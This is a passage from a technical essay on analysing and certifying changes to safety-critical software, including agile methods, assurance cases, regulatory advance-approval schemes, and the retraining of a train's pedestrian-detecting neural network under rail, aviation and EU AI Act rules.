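7. After the last sprint, the team validates the whole system for safety and reliability.

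For the train, step 3 lets the team discuss the filter's delay while the design is still easy to change. A conventional analysis would come earlier, when the request might be only to "smooth the speed readings" and nobody had chosen a filter.

But under IEC 61508, permission to start a modification depends on the results of the impact analysis, and in SafeScrum only the brief analysis exists when that permission is needed. An assessor might accept this if the permission covered one sprint at a time and could be withdrawn after a bad finding in step 3 or step 5.

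Teams also have to decide which changes need a new analysis. *Change Impact Analysis in Agile Development*, by Stålhane, Katta and Myklebust, adapts SafeScrum to IEC 60880, a software standard for nuclear power plants. Only changes that alter the safety requirements go through a new impact analysis, while corrections of errors found in testing normally go straight to the backlog. The wet-rail fix could easily skip the new analysis, because it corrects an error and the written requirements set no limit on delay. Someone would then have to remember the 0.3 seconds during sprint planning. The version by Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues is safer here, because the developer analyzes even a "simple" change and records why it is simple.

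SafeScrum makes the analysis faster but doesn't remove the wait for approval. A sprint produces software that the team can demonstrate, often only in a simulator, and the supplier still needs permission to put it on trains. Stålhane and colleagues expected the method to shorten final validation and make certification cheaper. When they described it, nobody had used it in industry, though they had started two pilot projects in Norway.

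### Regenerating evidence after a change

Another approach links the safety argument to automated checks, so a tool can rerun the checks and rebuild the argument after a change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes this for a system's whole life but implements only the part that engineers use during design.

They demonstrated it on a model of an imaginary robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. An engineer writes a file of properties the robot must have, such as always stopping at the higher threshold. When the engineer saves the file, the tool runs a model checker, a program that examines every state the model can reach. The tool then writes an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with one claim for each property and the model checker's result as evidence.

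This saves engineers from copying results by hand, which is slow and error-prone. However, the tool responds to changes in the properties file, and a new software release usually changes the software's behaviour but not its required properties. As the researchers describe it, an engineer who edited only the robot's model would keep the old argument until they saved the properties file again. Engineers also have to link the results of a second model checker by hand and mark the claims that need monitoring in service. The monitoring and the tools for handling later changes are future work.

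*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* deals with many versions of one product, a problem the robot example doesn't have. Its example is a family of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. The optional features allow 20 valid configurations, and the researchers built one argument for all of them that a pump stops delivering a drug as soon as an alarm sounds. Each part of the argument is labelled with the configurations it applies to.

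They then added a feature that lets users program the infusion, and extended the visual display to show past infusions. The family grew to 25 configurations. Their tool sorted the argument as follows.

| Configuration | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pump without a display | Reuse | Its model hasn't changed |
| Existing pump with a display | Recheck | The model-checking result describes the old model |
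| New pump with programmable infusion | Revise | The feature adds an alarm that the argument doesn't cover |

A manufacturer could therefore release the update to the first group immediately and hold it back for the others. A railway could do the same with a mixed fleet. The researchers proved mathematically that the method gives the same answer for each configuration as a separate analysis would, provided the argument follows already-verified templates. If the method can't determine whether a change affects an argument written in ordinary prose, it marks that argument for rechecking.

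The researchers designed the pump argument themselves to demonstrate the method, and it was only partial. Like the robot example, it relies on a model of the software. If a new display function took processor time from the alarm, the model might not show it, and "reuse" would be the wrong answer for any pump running the new code. An assessor would therefore want evidence that the model matches the release, and that evidence also needs updating with each release.

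### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also do part of its work before anyone writes the update. Under UN Regulation 156, regulators approve a road vehicle manufacturer's update process. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024.

An approval authority or its technical service first audits the manufacturer's software update management system. The manufacturer must show that it can identify which vehicles an update suits, check that the update works with their other software and hardware, and assess its effect on safety and on any type-approved system. A manufacturer that passes the audit receives a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer records whether it affects the vehicle's compliance with the rules it was approved under. The manufacturer can release an update that doesn't affect compliance without asking the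 authority, but must apply for an extended or new approval if it does.

The regulation also requires a vehicle to return to the previous software version or enter a safe state if a remote update fails. The software covered by each type approval has an identification number, which an inspector can use to compare the vehicle with its paperwork.

Under a December 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The normal rules apply to any other change.

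| Scheme | What the regulator accepts in advance | Who decides whether a change qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer's update process | The manufacturer |
| FDA change control plan | Particular changes and the tests they must pass | The manufacturer, using the plan |
| Minor aircraft changes in the EU | A design organisation's ability to classify and approve them | The design organisation |
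| Changes to EU rail vehicles | No comparable range of changes or process | Whoever manages the change |

Aviation's rules for minor changes already resemble Regulation 156, and EASA's exception for parameters within a verified range works like a small change control plan. Railways are the furthest from either scheme, and CER wants them to copy aviation. Under its proposal, an organisation with suitable staff and processes could certify its own changes up to a certain size, and an outside body would audit it periodically. New trains and major modifications would still need an outside technical assessment.

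CER also wants authorities to approve one modification for many vehicle types at once. In France, companies making the same radio modification to thousands of vehicles sorted the 132 vehicle types into 12 groups, so the notified body made 12 assessments instead of 132. ERA's online system couldn't accept a joint application, so the companies still had to submit 132 separate applications.

When a regulator approves a process, the manufacturer decides which updates need outside review and has the same incentive to classify changes as minor as companies in railways and aviation. An audit may show that a company has a sound method for impact analysis, but an engineer can still miss the one document that mentions 0.3 seconds. A change control plan gives the company less freedom because the regulator has already seen the changes and the tests.

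An authority can still approve an unsafe change in advance if the plan's conditions are incomplete. Suppose it agreed that the train's speed filter could use the middle value of either three or five readings, with a limit of 400 milliseconds for the brake request. With five readings, three must be above the speed limit before the software reacts. If all readings are correct, this takes at most 100 + 200 + 98 = 398 milliseconds, which is within the time limit. If one reading is falsely low, it can take 498 milliseconds, which is too long. If the plan specified only the number of readings, or required tests only with correct ones, the authority would have approved an unsafe filter. The plan should require the software to meet the time limit even with one false reading.

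### Whether speed weakens independent review

An assessor has to confirm the baseline, check the records and write a report for every release, however small. Suppose this fixed work takes 4 days per release, the assessor has 60 days a year for the train's software, and the supplier makes 24 changes a year.

| Releases a year | Days of fixed work | Days left for the changes | Days for each change |
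|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 56 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 44 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 48 | 12 | 0.5 |

With monthly releases, the assessor has about a fifth as much time for each change, even though the supplier makes no more changes than before. Automating checks of baselines and records could help more than hiring assessors, because it would reduce the fixed work in each release. More assessors would also solve the problem, but CER reports that notified bodies and similar assessors are already overloaded and sometimes turn work away.

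Small changes are easier to analyse in some respects. Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues expect safety analysis of small increments to be more focused and give better results, but they don't measure this. Ten changes can interact in 45 pairs, and splitting them into five releases of two doesn't remove any pairs, since each new change can still interact with those already in service. But engineers study only two unfamiliar changes at a time, and if something goes wrong after a release, they have two new possible causes to check instead of ten. The risk is that nobody looks at the cumulative impact of all ten.

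The best-documented failure of a fast release schedule is the F-35 fighter, whose developers tried to deliver new software every six months. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that the process was "not working", that it delayed planned work and produced poor software, and that changes often made the aircraft's software unstable or disrupted other functions. DOT&E later concluded that the six-month pace had been neither achievable nor sustainable, and that attempting it had delayed new capabilities compared with the original schedule.

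This supports the objection only in part. The test office was judging military usefulness, not safety certification, and each F-35 increment could contain many changes, so this wasn't a test of small releases. Problems also continued into the 2025 financial year. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* describes software that was unsuitable for dedicated operational testing even though it mainly moved existing functions to new hardware, and doesn't attribute this to the pace of releases. Still, the F-35 shows that a fixed date can lead to software being released before it is ready, and no comparable field evidence supports the claim that small changes improve safety analysis.

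A supplier can release to service less often than it finishes sprints. The train's team could analyse and test changes every month, put a release into service every three months, and reserve some of the assessor's days for urgent safety corrections. The team could then submit an urgent correction as a separate application, based on the last approved release, without waiting for unrelated changes.

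## Changing a machine-learned component

Impact analysis is easier when an engineer can say what each part of the software does. That is much harder with a machine-learned component, because its behaviour comes from training on examples. Suppose the train gets a forward-facing camera and a neural network that detects people on the track and signals the braking software to stop the train. Developers supply labelled images instead of writing rules for recognising a person. A training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that turn an image into an answer, until most answers match the labels.

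Engineers can store a trained model's weights in a versioned file. Retraining produces a new file, so it is a change like any other, but much of the usual method for analysing changes does not work on it.

### Where the trace links stop

An engineer can trace a limit on braking delay to the lines of code that implement the speed filter, but can't trace "detect people at night" to particular weights, because the same weights help to process every image. CENELEC notes in its guidance on machine learning that, unlike with ordinary software, developers don't break system requirements down into traceable components.

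Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the same problem for aircraft. They add that the usual measures of test coverage lose their value. Every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

Retraining can therefore change the network's output for any image. If developers add pictures of snow to improve detection in winter, the new version may miss someone on a dry summer evening. Language models present a similar problem. According to the survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), even seemingly harmless further training can weaken established safety behaviour, so developers need to check safety separately from gains in ability.

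Trace links still work outside the network, leading from it to the braking software, the timing analysis and the hazard analysis. However, an engineer can easily miss the effect on a confidence threshold. Suppose the braking software acts only when the network reports at least 80% confidence, a threshold chosen for the old version. A new version might distinguish people from signal posts just as well but report lower confidence. If the threshold stayed the same, the train would then no longer stop for some people it used to stop for.

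### The same score with different failures

The developer tests both versions of the network on the same 10,000 images, each showing a person on the track. Each version misses the person in 200 images, so both score 98%, but the two sets of missed images have only 100 in common.

| | New version detects the person | New version misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version detects the person** | 9,700 | 100 |
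| **Old version misses the person** | 100 | 100 |

The new version fixes 100 failures and introduces 100 others, so a report that gave only the score would show no change. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, would also show no difference because it compares the number of fixed cases with the number of broken ones, so someone has to look at the images.

The next table shows what they might find.

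| Images | Number | Old version misses | New version misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,500 | 170 (1.8%) | 110 (1.2%) |
| Night | 500 | 30 (6%) | 90 (18%) |
| All | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |

The new version is better by day but three times as likely to miss someone at night. This doesn't show in the overall score because only one image in twenty is of a night scene. If half of all encounters with people on the track happened at night, the old version would miss 3.9% of them and the new one 9.6%.

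A network that misses a person in one image may detect them in the next, which the camera takes a fraction of a second later. However, consecutive images look alike, so the network will often miss the person again. The developer should test the network on video sequences that include the new failures before deciding how serious they are.

It seems better to set a failure limit for each important subgroup before training begins than to reject every version with a new failure, which would block almost all retraining, including updates that save lives overall. The developer then has to collect enough images of each subgroup to check its limit. If the model misses no one in 20 pictures of people in snow, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

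### What the record must add

For the speed filter, comparing the old and new code would largely provide the detailed specification that EN 50716 requires. Two weight files would differ slightly in millions of numbers, and no one could tell from those differences what had changed in practice, so the record has to describe how the developer produced the new file.

| What to record | Example for the camera | Why a reviewer needs it |
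|---|---|---|
| Training data versions | Image set 7, which adds 12,000 winter pictures to set 6 | To see what the network had to learn from |
| Labelling rules | A person counts if any part of the body is visible; before, half had to be | To know what counts as a correct answer |
| Training settings | Network design, number of training rounds, random starting values | To repeat the training or explain a difference |
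| Intended operating conditions | Day and night, up to 160 km/h, no heavy fog | To judge whether the images match real journeys |
| Results by subgroup | Misses by light, weather, distance and posture | To find failures that the overall score hides |

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance says developers should document each model version in enough detail to trace it from raw data through training to the installed file. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for a smaller one on the vehicle, sometimes with less precise arithmetic. Under the guidance, they also have to document this conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the network's behaviour. A new on-board processor needs an impact analysis too, even if the weights stay the same.

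Under the new labelling rule in the table, the test set includes people whom developers ignored under the old rule. A score based on the old labels can't be compared with one based on the new labels, so the developer has to score both versions of the component with the same set.

When the old version misses people in some images, developers naturally add those images to the training data. If the images also stay in the test set, the new version may pass because it has adapted to them. The test then gives little evidence that the new version would detect similar people in other places, so developers need new images for the test.

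### Finding the damage to the safety argument

Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) apply impact analysis to safety arguments about machine learning in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*. They concentrate on the claim that developers used sufficient data. Their method starts from a change in the inputs a component has to handle. It analyses, qualitatively and quantitatively, how that change affects the datasets, performance requirements and other work products, then recommends responses to safety engineers. They built the method into FASTEN, a safety engineering tool, and demonstrated it on pedestrian detection for automated driving.

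For the train, the method would suit an operator who wanted to run through tunnels for the first time. The old images might contain no tunnels, so the claim that the data were sufficient would no longer hold. Engineers would need to collect new images and perhaps set a separate detection target. The method seems less suited to the 100 new failures, because the inputs stayed the same and only the weights changed.

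*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) describes a method that could catch those failures. It turns each piece of evidence in a safety case into a measurable quantity or a logical formula, and tags each part of the argument with what it is about. A tool can then search the argument and highlight evidence that is no longer valid. The paper's example is an emergency braking system that uses a camera. In the train's case, the tool would flag the new version if the safety case contained the condition "misses at night stay below 8%", but not if it contained only "misses stay below 3%".

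Both methods therefore still depend on someone choosing the right subgroups in advance.

### A safety case for a system that keeps changing

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, had already included adaptation and change over time among their reusable arguments for autonomous systems. A proposal from January 2026 sets out a more specific argument for updates. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and designed four reusable patterns, one of them for systems that developers continually modify. Its main claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." Four things support the claim:

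1. A formal change-control procedure governs the update, including any return to the old version.
2. The new version shows no statistically significant degradation on safety benchmarks, compared with the previous version or another system.
3. Safety performance indicators, which are measurements from the running system, stay within limits that the developer declared beforehand.
4. An audit trail shows that someone revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

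All evidence carries a date and a link to earlier versions, so an old test report can't silently support a new model.

The second item is the weakest, since the two versions of the train's network would pass it if the benchmark gave only a total. It could also let a system get worse in small steps. Suppose each update breaks 110 cases and fixes 90. The 20 additional failures aren't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the update passes. A network that started with 200 failures would have 300 after five such updates, although each version passed against the one before it. The pattern allows a comparison with another system, so a developer could prevent this by also comparing every new version with the first approved one.

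The third item might eventually reveal the night-time problem, but only after the new version had entered service. That is a poor substitute for sorting the test results by subgroup before release, because the network is meant to detect people on the track.

Lee and colleagues wrote the pattern for a wide range of AI, including language models that an outside company may update without the user's knowledge. Their case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Mistakes in such a system can be costly and unfair, but the case study doesn't test whether the pattern would satisfy an assessor of a train or aircraft.

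### The railway standard

CENELEC's standard marks artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to SIL 4 in a table of software design techniques. A supplier may still use them, but must explain why in the Software Quality Assurance Plan or a document it refers to. The assessor must accept the standard's approved combinations of techniques if the supplier has applied them correctly, but none of them includes machine learning, so the supplier must also persuade the assessor to accept it.

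That will be difficult. The guidance lists four problems that CENELEC isn't confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or those under development:

- making sure that the training data are accurate and complete enough
- verifying a program whose structure engineers can't analyse
- checking that the network has learned the right function
- dealing with tiny changes to an image that completely change the answer

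The training program and the software that runs the network are ordinary software, and EN 50716 applies to them in the ordinary way.

The table has no recommendation for or against machine learning at Basic Integrity. A supplier could therefore classify the camera system at that level and treat it as an extra aid. The network would need the same separation from the SIL 4 braking function as the diagnostic log, and the safety case couldn't rely on it to detect anyone. This seems a sensible way to gain experience, provided nobody later relies on the camera without reclassifying it.

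### Aviation and road vehicles

Aviation's new rules for AI are further along but unfinished. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and a draft of the third issue of its technical guidance on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Comments on the proposed rules closed in March. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses in September, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

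Until then, EASA handles applications case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none in items at level A or B. The FAA also wants to begin with less critical uses. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small level D neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to pilots. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Retraining this network should be easier to check than retraining the one for the train's camera, because the developer can use the old algorithm to calculate the right answer for any test.

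The industry standard for developing such systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the new target. According to EUROCAE, a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

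Road vehicles already have ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard. The clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 cover data, safety analysis, assurance arguments and measures during operation, according to an outline by the safety company exida (2025). A carmaker that retrains a network could use those clauses, alongside ISO 26262's rules on changes, to decide what to check.

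### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that apply in phases, requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system. A change made after the system goes on the market is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

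Under this test, retraining the camera network could count as substantial even if the score stayed the same, because the network had become much worse at night and the Act requires suitable accuracy and robustness. A new use can also bring new duties without retraining. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for a low-risk purpose and later used in a high-risk area.

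But the test doesn't apply directly to trains, aircraft or cars. The Act mostly leaves products covered by those industries' approval laws to those laws, and requires future rules under them to take account of its requirements for high-risk systems. Article 108 sets this obligation for aviation, and EASA has proposed rules in response. The provision on new assessments after a substantial modification is in a different section of the Act from the high-risk requirements, so it doesn't carry over automatically. The railway tests for major and significant changes weren't written with retraining in mind, but a railway supplier still has to use them.

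### Frozen models and models that learn in service

The network described so far stays the same between releases. A developer could instead let it adjust its own weights while the train runs, for example by learning from each false alarm that a driver cancels. The FAA calls a network that stays fixed between releases "learned" AI and one that keeps adjusting in operation "learning" AI.

| Source | Frozen at release | Learns in service |
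|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 | Not recommended at SIL 1 to 4, but possible with a justification | Conflicts with the duty to analyse and authorise each change first |
| EASA's proposed rules | Allowed, with retraining as a controlled change | Not permitted |
| FAA | The focus of its first approvals | Not part of its first approvals |
| EU AI Act, where it applies directly | New assessment after a substantial modification | Allowed within limits set in advance |

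Only the AI Act expressly allows a system to keep learning in service. Changes that result from this learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them and their effect on performance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the advance approval of changes to medical devices in the United States. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that assessment of medical devices traditionally depended on getting the same result under the same conditions, so allowing learning in service departs from older practice.

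The pattern by Lee and colleagues covers frequent retraining, but its main claim is about one particular update. A network that adjusted itself after every journey would need a new comparison and approval each time, which would defeat the purpose of letting it learn by itself.

EASA's approach keeps most of the benefit of learning in service. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency expects learning to happen offline and new versions to be introduced through controlled, documented changes, while operators monitor performance in service. The train could record each false alarm, and the developer could use the recordings to train the next version and test it before release. The network would improve more slowly, and a known weakness would remain until the next approval.

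For a railway, that delay seems worth accepting. If 50 trains each learned from their own journeys, the operator would soon have 50 different neural networks to test, and after an accident, investigators would need the exact weights the train was using at the time.
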